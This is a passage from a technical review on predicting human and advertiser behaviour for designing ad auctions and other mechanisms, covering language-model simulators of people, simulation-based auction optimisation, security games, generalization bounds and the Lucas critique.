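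A gain in accuracy does not prove that the simulated players are realistic. The full mixture resembled real players less closely than the language-based rule with learning, but it produced better training data. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the random choices make the trained model more robust.

The study is a limited guide to real platforms. Its scripted experts do not learn, whereas a hotel owner would change tactics once travellers stopped believing the reviews. The 1,179 scripts include the six used in the test, but no platform has a complete list of the strategies its participants might use. The data also exclude players who gave up, who probably learned least, so the assumption of steady improvement may fit them badly.

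### New games and new populations

The rules of the hotel game stayed the same throughout. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) tests predictions under new rules, using language models as stand-ins for people. It begins with an example of why testing on a random split of the data is not enough. Suppose people who may share 20 dollars with a stranger offer between 6 and 9. A language model instructed to pick a random number from 6 to 9 will pass a test on any random split of these data, but it will offer more than the total when there are only 5 dollars to share. The instruction "You are self-interested but fair" might work for both sums, but only a test with a different sum can distinguish it from the first instruction.

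For their main test, Manning and Horton defined a family of 883,320 games in which two players each pick a number, earn points for it and may win a bonus that depends on both numbers. The games differ in the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it. They drew 1,500 games at random and collected usable choices from 4,249 people, about three per game. They predicted these choices with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, using a mixture of ten instructions that describe different depths of strategic reasoning. They had fitted the mixture months earlier to the choices of fewer than 200 people playing a single game.

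In the average game, this predictor gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without instructions. It gave them 1.38 times as much as an equilibrium prediction with some random play mixed in did, and 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model, a standard theory in which players reason to different depths. The last comparison is slightly unfair to the theory, because its one parameter came from older research rather than the data used to fit the instructions. Since the games are a random sample, the results should apply to the whole family of games. But each person played only once, so the results do not cover agents who learn.

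A change of population also mattered. When Manning and Horton had people recruited online play close copies of the original game and two variants, their choices differed noticeably from those of the original players. In two of the three games, the fitted predictor matched the new players' choices more closely than the original human data did. Advertisers in a new country may also behave differently, even in an auction that the platform has plenty of data on.

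Whether theories or flexible models transfer better seems to depend on how varied the training data are. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) found that economic models of choices between lotteries carried over to new domains more reliably than two machine-learning methods. But *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) found that a neural network trained on over 90,000 decisions from more than 2,400 games predicted people's choices better than the leading theories. Most platforms have logs from only a handful of auction rules, which is a reason to keep some theory in the model.

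### Centaur and its critics

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a model meant to predict human choices in general. Centaur is a version of Llama, Meta's open language model, trained further on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The table gives the geometric mean of the probabilities each model assigned to the choices people actually made, calculated from the published errors.

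| What was new in the test | Centaur | Llama without further training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Number of options (three) | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Type of task (logical reasoning) | 19% | 15% | none |

Centaur also did well in other tests, including economic games. But the three-option task differs less from the training data than it seems to, because that data included similar tasks with two options and with more than three. Namazova and colleagues add that the comparison puts the psychological models at a disadvantage, because researchers normally fit them to each participant separately.

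Other critics doubt that Centaur uses the description of the task. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) reports a test on four tasks that Centaur predicts particularly well. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychological models in all four tasks when the instructions were replaced by an order always to answer "J", and in two when everything except the sequence of past choices was removed. These results suggest that much of its accuracy comes from patterns such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate choices. This is a concern for a platform because a change of rules could alter those patterns. The results don't show that Centaur ignores the task, however, because it was most accurate with the full text and past choices are legitimate evidence about the next one.

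The results are weaker still when Centaur has to generate whole series of choices. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur earned about as much total reward as people in one task and explored about as much. Namazova and colleagues simulated the same task and found that, unlike people, Centaur did not explore more when it had more choices ahead of it. In the game where the two options swap, Centaur never switched in some runs. Llama without the extra training behaved more like the benchmark learning model than Centaur did, although it was worse than Centaur at one-step prediction. On a card-sorting task absent from Centaur's training data, a specialised model beat Centaur at both prediction and simulation.

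### Which large models predict people best

A more capable language model is not always a better stand-in for a person. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) found that leading models can play repeated rock-paper-scissors with more strategic depth than people do.

Training a language model to be a helpful assistant can make it worse at predicting what people do in repeated games. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a version trained further to give answers people approve of. On 10,050 human decisions in repeated bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and matrix games, the base model's predictions correlated better with what people did in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In games played only once, the further-trained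 version did better in 57 of 71. It also did better in most comparisons in the first round of the repeated bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games, but lost its lead from the second round on. The researchers' explanation is that people begin roughly as textbooks recommend and then start to retaliate, bluff and return favours, which the further training teaches models not to do. Agents on a platform interact repeatedly, so a base model looks like the better starting point. However, a platform needs accurate probabilities to forecast revenue, and correlation does not show whether the predicted probabilities are accurate.

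Many language models also predict too little variation between people. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, compared eight language models with ten "decision models", a new kind that assigns a probability to each option instead of writing text. In a survey on household spending, most of the language models matched the spread of people's answers less well than assuming every answer was equally likely. The leading decision models matched the spread better than the language models in all three settings, although the language models were better at predicting the typical choice in economic games.

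The third setting was a field experiment in which applicants to a call centre chose between a standard job and a more flexible one at different wages. As the wage gap changed, applicants' choices shifted gradually from one job to the other. The leading decision models also predicted a gradual shift, but the language models predicted an abrupt one. A labour marketplace that relied on the language models to set pay would expect no reaction to small cuts and then a sudden mass departure.

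### When the predictor sets the rules

In all these tests, people made their choices without any influence from the predictor. The hotel experts followed scripts written in advance, and Manning and Horton drew their games at random. When a platform uses a behaviour model to choose its auction rules, however, advertisers' bids affect the model and the model affects the prices they pay. Saxena and colleagues mention the economists' version of this problem, the Lucas critique, according to which behavioural rules may stop holding when policy changes because people adapt. Held-out data from past rule changes can show how people adapted to those changes, but a platform can observe how they respond to rules that keep changing with the model's forecasts only by running trials with the predictor deployed.

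## Choosing a mechanism by simulating the agents' response

A platform cannot run a live trial of every auction design it might adopt. With a model of advertisers' behaviour, it can simulate hundreds of designs first and run live trials of only the few that look best. The simulation has to account for how advertisers would change their bids in response to each design.

### The two-level procedure

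He and colleagues choose an auction by solving two nested optimisation problems. The inner problem is to fit the behaviour model, the linear rule with Gaussian error, to the log. The outer problem is to find the auction that earns the most on the bids the model predicts for it. Older approaches are special cases: the economists' method solves for an equilibrium in the inner step instead of fitting data, and replay uses the old bids whatever the auction.

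To score one candidate auction, the platform starts from an initial set of bids and repeats four steps:

1. Draw one period of searches at random from the user log.
2. Rank the ads under the candidate auction, and work out the clicks and prices.
3. Compile each advertiser's report of impressions, clicks and average cost per click.
4. Draw each advertiser's next bid from the behaviour model, given its present bid and its report.

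For each candidate, He and colleagues simulate 1,000 rounds and use the average revenue per round as the score. The second step needs its own small model, because a log records clicks on ads only in the positions where users saw them. In their experiment, they multiply the probability that users would click an ad in the top position by a discount for its actual position.

This example uses the three advertisers from the first table in this report, who bid 4, 3 and 1 dollars and have click probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.06. The candidate auction ranks them by bid times the square root of click probability (an exponent of 0.5). The example assumes that each round has 200 searches and that an ad in second place gets half the clicks it would get in first. It also assumes that all three advertisers follow the linear rule used earlier for advertiser A, in which the next bid is 0.95 times the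 current bid, minus 0.01 per click, minus 0.05 times the cost per click, plus 0.30. For brevity, it uses expected clicks and the centre of the bell curve instead of random draws.

In the first round, A's ranking score is 4 × √0.05 = 0.894, B's is 3 × √0.10 = 0.949 and C's is 1 × √0.06 = 0.245. B takes first place and pays 0.894 ÷ √0.10 = 2.83 dollars per click. A takes second place and pays 0.245 ÷ √0.05 = 1.10 per click. B gets 20 clicks and A gets 5, so the platform earns 62.0 dollars. B then lowers its bid to 0.95 × 3 − 0.01 × 20 − 0.05 × 2.83 + 0.30 = 2.81. A keeps its bid at 4.00, and C, which got no clicks, raises its bid to 1.25. The table shows two more rounds, along with the revenue from the same calculation with an exponent of 1, which is the standard auction.

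| Round | Bids of A, B and C | First place | Second place | Revenue | Revenue in the standard auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00, 3.00, 1.00 | B, 20 clicks at 2.83 | A, 5 clicks at 1.10 | 62.0 | 46.0 |
| 2 | 4.00, 2.81, 1.25 | A, 10 clicks at 3.97 | B, 10 clicks at 0.97 | 49.4 | 47.4 |
| 3 | 3.80, 2.82, 1.49 | B, 20 clicks at 2.68 | A, 5 clicks at 1.63 | 61.8 | 48.6 |

If the old bids were replayed, the candidate would earn 35% more revenue in every round. In the simulation, its lead is 35% in the first round, 4% in the second and 27% in the third. Because the lead varies so much from round to round, the procedure averages over many rounds.

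He and colleagues use genetic programming to search for the best auction. They score ten candidates, produce ten new ones by combining, altering or copying the old ones, and repeat this for 50 generations. In their experiment the candidates differ only in the exponent, so trying a grid of values would have worked as well. Genetic programming is useful if the platform wants to consider arbitrary formulas for the quality score.

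Simulating 1,000 rounds for each of 500 candidates is slow, so the procedure reuses simulated bids. If a candidate's exponent is within 0.01 of one already simulated, the platform uses those bids and recalculates only the revenue under the candidate's own rule. With exponents between 0 and 2, it would never need more than about 200 simulations. The shortcut assumes that advertisers would not react to such a small change in the exponent. This is the same assumption that makes replay unreliable, but applied only to very small changes. A wider tolerance would save more time but bring the method closer to replay.

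### The experiment with simulated bidders

He et al. used 300 days of logs from a commercial search engine, covering ten keywords and 1,053 advertisers. They trained on the first 100 days and tested on the other 200.

| Method of choosing the exponent | Revenue compared with the standard auction |
|---|---|
| Two-level procedure | +8.9% |
| Highest revenue in the worst equilibrium | +2.2% |
| Highest revenue on the old bids, as if they would not change | −4.8% |

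The 2.2% gain was not statistically significant. The two-level procedure was significantly better than both the standard auction and the worst-case design, and the auction tuned on old bids was significantly worse than the standard one.

However, the bidders in this test were simulated, so the results don't show how real advertisers respond to a new auction. He and colleagues took the click rates and the first day's bids from the log, and set each advertiser's value per click to its highest recorded bid. A simulation generated all the later bids, for both training and testing. It used the three types of bidder mentioned earlier: those who respond optimally to their rivals' actual bids, those who know only how many rivals to expect and how those rivals' bids are distributed, and those who never change their own bids. He and colleagues drew the proportions of the three types at random 100 times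 and averaged the results.

The experiment is still a fair test of whether a crude model fitted to one auction can pick a better one. The model did so even though none of the three types follows the linear rule and all the training bids came from the standard auction. The loss from tuning on old bids is also striking, given that on average about a third of the bidders never reacted at all.

The sizes of the gains and losses are weak evidence about real auctions, because they depend on the assumed mix of bidders. If nobody ever changed a bid, tuning on old bids would be the best method. The assumption that some bidders best-respond is especially doubtful, since He and colleagues themselves argue that real advertisers cannot see their rivals' bids, and best response predicted real bids badly in both field comparisons described earlier. Simulated bidders who react too strongly make replay look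 worse than it is. The comparison with the worst-case design is also a little unfair, because a design that protects revenue in the worst equilibrium usually gives up some average revenue.

### Trials with real people

The best evidence that the approach can work on people comes from small economic games. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) studies a game in which four players receive coins in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and the mechanism then divides it among the players. One player receives 10 coins a round, and the other three all receive the same amount, between 2 and 10.

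The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people had played in pilot games, and added a formula that predicts votes from players' payouts relative to their endowments. A learning algorithm then adjusted the redistribution rule to win as many of the simulated players' votes as possible. New people played under this rule and a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted to play again. More votes for a rule made them more likely to play under it for extra money.

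| Rival rule | Votes for the simulated design | Number of voters |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% | 776 |
| Returns in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% | 740 |
| Returns in proportion to the fraction of the endowment contributed | 54.5% | 1,744 |
| A rule designed with rational simulated players | 57.2% | 736 |
| Decisions by trained human referees | 62.4% | 244 |

The fourth row is the most relevant to platforms, because the two designs differed only in the model of the players. The rule designed for rational players paid out mainly to the three poorer players. Real people in the richer role soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. When all four players had equal endowments, the two designs did about equally well, so the learned model helped only where real people differed from rational players. Human data may not always be necessary, though. *Deep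 mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews a rule that researchers trained on simulated learners in the same game, and that also worked on people.

#### Collecting data under the new rules

The researchers trained the virtual players in the redistribution game on data from people who had played under a variety of rules, and they could collect more data after each test. A platform with a log from a single auction is in a worse position. To find good rules, it needs a model of how people behave under them, but it can get the data only by using those rules or similar ones. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a "general paradox" of designing mechanisms around human behaviour.

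Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *HCMD-zero*, dealt with it by alternating between data collection and design. They began with a random redistribution rule, recorded people playing under it, fitted a model, improved the rule and recruited new people to play under it. They limited how much the rule could change in each cycle so that the model did not have to extrapolate too far. After seven cycles, which involved 1,656 participants and cost about $40,000, the rule won 54.3% of votes against the strongest simple rival. That falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.06), so it is safer to conclude that the two rules were about equally popular. The method needed about a quarter as many games as the earlier study.

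The cycles also provide some evidence that behaviour changes with the rules. On contributions from the fourth cycle, the second cycle's model had an error 23.3% higher than the fourth cycle's model, and the third cycle's model had an error 13.8% higher. Balaguer and colleagues attribute these differences to changes in behaviour, but some of the difference must have another cause, because the fourth model's training data included the test contributions and later models had more data.

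#### Later games

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, tested a harder game, in which current choices affect what is available later. A mechanism hands out resources from a shared pool to four players, who keep some and return the rest. Returned resources grow by 40%, but the pool can run out. The researchers trained virtual players on several hundred human games, whose allocation rules were random mixtures of equal shares and shares proportional to what each player had last returned.

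They then trained a mechanism on the virtual players and tested it on new people, with 40 groups playing under each rule. Players under the trained mechanism earned about 150% more in total than under the best hand-written rule, and their earnings were more equal. The mechanism typically cut off players who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer.

The second experiment is more informative about the model. The researchers studied the trained mechanism and wrote a simpler rule that gives proportional shares until the pool is nearly full and equal shares after that. The virtual players had not been trained on any games under this rule, but simulations with them correctly predicted that it would beat proportional shares and earn about as much as the trained mechanism. The model therefore succeeded at predicting behaviour under a new rule, although that rule only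 switches between two kinds of allocation that were both in the training data. In a later experiment, groups played three games in a row, and an updated mechanism's results improved from the first game to the third, so its advantage was not only due to players needing time to work out the rules.

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) used simulated players to train a program that recommends which members of a 16-person network should be linked. In each of 15 rounds, people chose whether to pay a small cost to benefit everyone linked to them. By the last round, 77.7% did so under the program, compared with 61.2% under a hand-written rule that clusters cooperative people together, 57.0% with random recommendations and 42.8% in a fixed network. Each figure comes from only 11 to 13 groups, but the differences are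 large.

These results are encouraging, but they only partly transfer to ad auctions. In all of these games, the designer wanted outcomes that were good for most of the players. A search engine's revenue is the advertisers' cost, so advertisers have reason to look for ways around any rule that raises it. They also have much more time to find them, since the games lasted less than an hour. When website publishers switched to first-price auctions, the initial jump in prices faded over one to two months.

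### Why the most accurate model may not choose the best rules

The behaviour model that predicts best on held-back data can be the wrong one for choosing a mechanism. Suppose one model predicts advertiser A's next bid to within 2 cents when A pays less than 1.50 a click, but wrongly predicts that A would bid the same as before at 3.00. Another model is off by 20 cents in ordinary rounds but correctly predicts that A would halve its bid at 3.00. If the log contains no price above 1.50, the first model will do better in every test on that log. The second is better for deciding whether to adopt ranking by bid alone, under which A would pay 3.00.

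Researchers met this problem in security games, where a defender spreads limited protection over several targets and an attacker then chooses one to attack. The defender might be a park service that sends out ranger patrols, and the attacker a poacher. Like a platform, the defender commits to a policy that others respond to. In *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2015) tried to explain why models that predicted attacks well had led to poor defences. They point out that earlier researchers had recorded many attacks against only a few defence strategies. In the extreme case, where all the data come from one strategy, a model can score perfectly by describing only the response to that strategy.

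For a model to lead to a nearly optimal defence, Sinha and colleagues require data near both the truly best strategy and the one chosen using the model. Without such data, the model may underrate the first, causing the defender to pass it over, or overrate the second. The share of the data near each strategy must exceed the cube root of a measure of the model's error, so even if that measure is only 0.001, more than 10% of the data must lie near each. Because nobody knows the best strategy in advance, they advise collecting responses to many different strategies instead of more responses to the same few.

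Most platform logs fail this test because they come from one auction or a few similar ones. The random mixtures in the shared-pool game are close to what Sinha and colleagues recommend. The cycles in the redistribution game produce data near each recommended rule, but they can still miss a better rule that is very different from any the researchers have tried. Tacchetti and colleagues note that models that imitate past behaviour do not predict a group's jump from one equilibrium to another, such as the sudden spread of telephones once enough people had one.

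#### Training a model for the decision

Even with good data, some errors matter more than others. Perrault, Wilder and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, give an example with three targets that are worth 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to the attacker. The defender can protect one target at a time and wants to prevent as many successful attacks as possible. Its best policy is to protect each of the two valuable targets half the time, so that half of all attacks succeed. (This follows the usual convention that an attacker with equally good options picks the one the defender prefers.)

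A defender who estimates the values as 0.5, 0.5 and 0 will choose exactly this policy, although the estimate for the third target is completely wrong. If the estimates are instead 0.38, 0.38 and 0.24, the errors are only a fifth as large, but the defender moves some protection to the third target and covers each of the others 44% of the time. The attacker then attacks one of those two, and 56% of attacks succeed.

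Perrault and colleagues therefore train the model to maximise the defender's estimated payoff instead of the accuracy of its predictions. They compared the two kinds of training on recorded attacks by people in two sets of 44 games, one with eight targets and the other with 24. The model trained for payoff had a prediction error 2% to 20% higher but led to better defences. When they varied the number of attacks available for training, its largest advantage in payoff was 28% with eight targets and 66% with 24, and the difference was clearly significant only with 24. In simulations, its errors were smaller for the targets that mattered most to the defender and larger for the rest. Its payoff advantage in the simulations shrank as the data increased, because a model that is accurate everywhere also leads to good decisions.

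Perrault and colleagues tested the new defences against simulated attacks, not real ones. They simulated people's responses with a standard formula in which a target's attractiveness and its level of protection have separate effects. The same formula was part of the training, so the comparison favours their method if real attackers behave differently.

An ad platform that trained its model for revenue would have the same difficulty. To calculate what a recommended auction would earn, it has to know how advertisers would bid in it, which is what the model is supposed to predict. Data from several auctions would avoid this problem. If a platform has tried ten variants of its auction in separate small markets, as Google does with its pricing changes, it can hold back some variants and check which behaviour model most accurately ranks them by the revenue they earned.

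## How far the simulated best mechanism can be trusted

A platform that simulates hundreds of auctions and adopts the one with the highest simulated revenue may choose one that only looked good because of errors in the simulation. In *Generalization Analysis for Game-Theoretic Machine Learning*, Li and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting shortfall, which is the long-run revenue of the best candidate auction minus that of the chosen one.

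### The two-term bound

Simulated revenue can be wrong because the behaviour model is wrong or because the simulation is too short. Suppose the two errors together never exceed 3 dollars a round for any candidate. The chosen auction may then really earn 3 dollars less than in the simulation, and the best auction 3 dollars more, so the shortfall is at most 6 dollars. Bounding the two errors separately gives

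shortfall ≤ 2 × K × C × (largest error in the response probabilities) + 2 × (largest simulation error among the candidates)

K is the most the platform can earn in a round. C measures how sensitive the long-run shares of the agents' behaviours are to small changes in the response probabilities. For the Low/High advertiser under the original rules, C is about 1.3. If the platform overestimates the probability of moving from Low to High by 0.001, it overestimates the long-run share of High bids by 0.05 percentage points. For the advertiser that keeps its bid 99% of the time, C is about 100, and the same error shifts the long-run share by almost 4 percentage points. So when advertisers rarely change their bids, an error that barely affects next-hour forecasts can distort the simulated revenue of an auction.

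Li and colleagues show that the probability that the behaviour error exceeds any given size shrinks exponentially as the behaviour log grows, both for counting and for the linear rule with Gaussian error. The error itself shrinks much more slowly, roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds. Li and colleagues need every response probability to be accurate, whereas Tian and colleagues average the error over the situations in the log. The stricter standard makes sense because a new auction may often put advertisers in situations that were rare under the old one.

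But both proofs assume away part of the difficulty. The proof for counting requires that every combination of bid, report and next bid can occur under the old auction, but the rules of an ad auction exclude some. The proof for the linear rule assumes that real advertisers follow a linear rule exactly, with unknown weights. If they did, data on cheap clicks would be enough to predict responses to expensive ones.

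### Grouping similar auctions

The simulation error has to be small for every candidate auction at once, and there may be infinitely many. The covering argument for families of behaviour models does not carry over directly, because each auction produces its own simulated bids. Li and colleagues first group auctions that lead to similar long-run behaviour and use one auction's simulated bids for its whole group, much as He and colleagues reuse bids for exponents within 0.01 of each other. Within each group, they then pick a finite set of auctions so that every auction in the group has revenue close to that of some auction in the set, when both are run on the shared bids. They use blocking to handle the dependence between rounds.

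Reusing bids adds an error of up to K × α × δ, where K is the most the platform can earn in a round, δ is the largest difference between auctions that share bids, and α is the most that long-run behaviour can shift per unit of difference. For example, if K is 100 dollars and changing the exponent by 0.01 alters behaviour in at most 2% of rounds, the added error is at most 2 dollars.

Li and colleagues apply the result to reserve prices, which are minimum bids that a search engine can set separately for each query. An advertiser pays the next-highest bid or the reserve, whichever is higher. If three advertisers bid $4, $3 and $1 a click for two positions and the search engine ranks them by bid alone, a reserve of $2 raises the second advertiser's price from $1 to $2. A reserve of $3.50 raises the first advertiser's price from $3 to $3.50 but removes the second ad.

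The number of representatives in each group provably grows no faster than a power of the number of simulated rounds, so the bound goes to zero. The exponent is 16 times the number of possible joint behaviours, times the pseudo-dimension, a measure of flexibility that is 1 if all queries have the same reserve. Three advertisers with ten bid levels each have 1,000 joint behaviours, so the exponent is 16,000 even with a single reserve. For an error of 5% of K, the formula requires tens of billions of blocks.

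A simpler argument gives a far lower figure. There are only 1,001 reserve prices in whole cents between 0 and 10 dollars, so by Hoeffding's inequality, about 2,100 independent rounds are enough to simulate all of them to that accuracy with 95% confidence. If the rounds are moderately dependent, it takes a few times as many.

The simpler argument also avoids the questionable assumption that a small change to the auction causes only a small change in long-run behaviour. Raising the reserve from 1.00 to 1.01 shuts out an advertiser that bids exactly 1.00, and that advertiser's reaction may change everyone else's bids. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail. They suggest sharing bids only between auctions whose estimated long-run behaviour is similar, but the platform then has to simulate every candidate auction, so sharing no longer saves time.

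### Two claims about data

Li and colleagues' conclusion that a platform needs more user data than behaviour data does not follow from their bound on the probability of a large shortfall. They rely on the bound falling exponentially with the number of behaviour rounds but more slowly with the number of user records. Both rates describe upper bounds, not the errors themselves. The slower rate also comes partly from their assumption that dependence between simulated rounds decays as a power of time, although it decays exponentially in the finite chains they study. Describing the faster rate as exponential leaves out a constant that depends on the square of the smallest transition probability, which is tiny when there are several advertisers.

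If the platform counts the Low/High advertiser's responses in 1,000 recorded rounds, its estimate of the long-run share of High bids under the new rules has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. If it instead knows the true responses and simulates 1,000 rounds, the standard error is about 1.8 points. Recorded and simulated rounds therefore matter about equally here.

In practice, behaviour data are probably scarcer than user data. An advertiser may respond to one report for every few hundred searches, and the platform can lengthen a simulation by redrawing searches from its log. User data could still run short if the mechanism is very detailed, for example if it sets a separate reserve price for each of a million queries.

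Li and colleagues also claim that sharing simulated bids is necessary when the class of mechanisms is infinite. They argue from a special case in which agents behave the same way under every mechanism. If each mechanism gets its own independent simulation, each simulation has some chance of being badly wrong, so among infinitely many, some are certain to be. The platform may then choose a mechanism only because its simulation overstated its performance.

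The argument is correct for independent simulations, but a platform does not have to draw new random numbers for each mechanism. In *PEGASUS* (2013), the simulator takes its random numbers as an input, so every candidate can face the same ones. In the special case, all mechanisms would then produce identical bids, as if they had shared them. Bartlett and Tewari prove in *Sample Complexity of Policy Search with Known Dynamics* that simulated averages converge for a whole class of policies at once if the policies and the simulator require only a limited amount of computation. They also prove that a finite pseudo-dimension is not enough. An infinite class therefore needs some restriction, but it does not need shared bids. Liu and colleagues also consider the analysis narrow because its guarantee relies so heavily on sharing them.

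### The same response under every mechanism

The bound assumes that agents respond to a given report in the same way under every mechanism, because it compares the fitted response table with a single true table. If their responses under a new mechanism can differ from the old ones by up to Δ, then by the same reasoning the bound grows by 2 × K × C × Δ. More data from the old mechanism do not reduce this term.

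In the Low/High example, the platform places another ad above the advertiser's, and the model predicts that the share of High bids will rise from 59% to 69%. Suppose the advertiser realises that a higher bid no longer wins the top place, so after a Low bid with few clicks it raises its bid with probability 0.3 instead of 0.6. The revenue figures below assume that the advertiser brings in $10 in a High round and $4 in a Low round under the original rules. For the new rules, they assume $7 and $2, plus $2.50 a round from the extra ad.

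| | Original rules | New rules, predicted | New rules, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of raising a Low bid after few clicks | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Low becomes High (average over users) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| High becomes Low (average over users) | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Long-run share of High bids | 59% | 69% | 53% |
| Revenue per round, in dollars | 7.55 | 7.94 | 7.14 |

The platform expects to gain 5% but loses 5%. Neither a million more rounds under the original rules nor a test on held-back rounds of the old log would reveal the error, because the figure of 0.6 is correct under those rules.

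The example is a case of the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued against simulating government policies with equations fitted to past data. The equations describe decisions that depend on what people expect. A new policy changes what they should expect, so it also changes the equations. For example, if a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, households that know it will end have little reason to cut their spending. They immediately spend a larger share of their after-tax income, so the old equation predicts their spending wrongly.

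Lucas accepted that the equations of his day gave good short-term forecasts, which forecasters kept accurate by refitting the equations as new data came in. He argued that this success was no evidence that the equations could predict the effects of a new policy. Likewise, if a platform refits its behaviour model every month, accurate next-day forecasts are no evidence that the model can predict the effects of a new mechanism.

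One defence is to make only small changes. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites economists who argue that people take a long time to notice a modest policy change, so estimates from old data remain usable in the meantime. This is a good reason for a platform to trust simulations of small changes more than those of large ones. The argument is weaker for a platform that raises prices slightly every month, because advertisers can notice the pattern. Lucas added that even slow reactions count towards a policy's effects.

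His remedy was for governments to follow rules that people know and understand, because people's reactions are then easier to predict. But search engines do not publish their full auction formulas, so an advertiser has to infer a change in the formula from its effects.

### What bidders did after a real change

Display advertising, the sale of ad space on websites, offers a test in which bidders were told of the change. In the switch that Goke and colleagues studied, publishers informed bidding intermediaries, and every bid request included the auction type. A bidder should bid what the ad space is worth to it in a second-price auction but less in a first-price auction, which the industry calls bid shading. *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization* (2020) gives the example of a bidder with a value of 10 dollars whose closest rival bids 1 dollar. In a first-price auction,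 a bid of 1.01 dollars leaves a profit of 8.99 dollars, while a bid of 10 dollars leaves none.

Alcobendas and Zeithammer (2023), in *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions*, had the individual bids that Goke and colleagues lacked. Their data cover one large platform from a month before it switched in early 2019 to three months after. They compared bids by the same bidder to show the same ad in the same place on the same page, and found that bids fell by about 5% on average.

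Bids fell far too little for most of the ads. Alcobendas and Zeithammer calculated the lowest value that would justify each new bid, given the competition it faced. For the average ad, the bidder behaved as if the ad space had become at least 30% more valuable on the day of the switch. About three quarters of the ads still had excessive bids after three months. Replaying the old bids would have predicted no fall, while equilibrium theory would have predicted an immediate and much larger one, so replay was probably closer for these ads.

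The website's revenue rose at first but returned to its old level after about five weeks. Gradual learning, which Goke and colleagues used to explain similar reversals, does not explain this one because the bidders in the study improved too little. Something else must have brought prices down, such as lower bids on new ads or changes by bidders outside the sample. The sample contained only ads that ran throughout the four months, and their managers may not have watched them closely.

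A four-week trial could have convinced the platform that the switch raised revenue. Alcobendas and Zeithammer warn that short trials of large rule changes are hard to interpret for this reason. The effect also varied between bidders and between exchanges. In three of the four switches Goke and colleagues studied, prices rose less for advertisers using the exchange's own bidding software than for the rest. Some exchanges reported large revenue losses after switching, according to *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023).

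These studies show that bidders adjust slowly and unevenly, but they do not directly test the assumption that the response table is fixed. Any platform with bid-level logs from before and after a past switch could do so by fitting a table to the earlier bids and reports and checking whether it predicts the later bids.

### Collecting data under more than one set of rules

The most direct remedy is to vary the rules while collecting data. A platform that always uses the rules it currently thinks best may never collect the data that would prove it wrong. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) analyses a decision maker who repeatedly sets a quantity x, such as an advertising budget, and observes

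outcome = a + b × x + noise

The decision maker updates its beliefs about a and b by Bayes' rule and uses them to choose x. As the beliefs settle, x settles too, and the data no longer show how the outcome depends on x. Under the conditions in the paper, the estimate of b almost always converges to a wrong value, even though the equation has the right form and the decision maker initially ruled nothing out.

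Randomly assigning searches to an old and a new auction varies the auction rules, but advertisers usually submit one bid for both. Suppose an exchange secretly runs a first-price auction for 1% of its ad space and a second-price auction for the rest. Bidders have almost no reason to shade their bids (bid below their value), so the first-price auction will look very profitable. If the exchange then adopts it everywhere, bidders will have a strong reason to shade, and much of that profit may disappear.

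Chawla, Hartline and Nekipelov (2017), in *Mechanism Redesign*, correct for this by assuming that the bids are in equilibrium for the mixture of the two auctions. They estimate the revenue of the new auction alone as a weighted sum of the sorted bids, with weights calculated from the rules. The error of their estimate grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the share of auctions run under the new rules. In an ideal experiment, in which bidders submitted separate equilibrium bids for each auction, it would grow with the square root of 1/ε. Cutting the share from 10% to 0.1% makes the error about 3 times as large, instead of 10 times as large in the ideal experiment.

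The method covers first-price auctions and auctions in which losers also pay, but not the generalized second-price auction. Its equilibrium assumption is also doubtful in the months after a change, judging by the display bidders. A platform can avoid both problems by applying each set of rules to whole markets, as Google does in its pricing experiments. The advertisers in a market then face only one set of rules and can adjust to it. But Chawla and colleagues point out that such a test shows which rules are better on average, not which are best for each market.

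#### Keeping preferences visible

The rules also determine what the platform can learn about advertisers from its log. If the reserve price is 50 cents, an advertiser that values a click at 40 cents has no reason to bid. If many such advertisers arrived, the platform could earn more by lowering the reserve, but it could not tell this from its log. Chawla, Hartline and Nekipelov (2014), in *Mechanism Design for Data Science*, propose giving up some revenue now so that preferences can still be inferred later.

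They argue more generally that bids are informative only where they affect the result. In an auction where all 100 bidders pay their bids but only the highest bidder wins, a bidder with a middling value has about a 1 in 2⁹⁹ chance of winning. That bidder has no reason to choose its tiny bid carefully, so the bid carries almost no information about its value.

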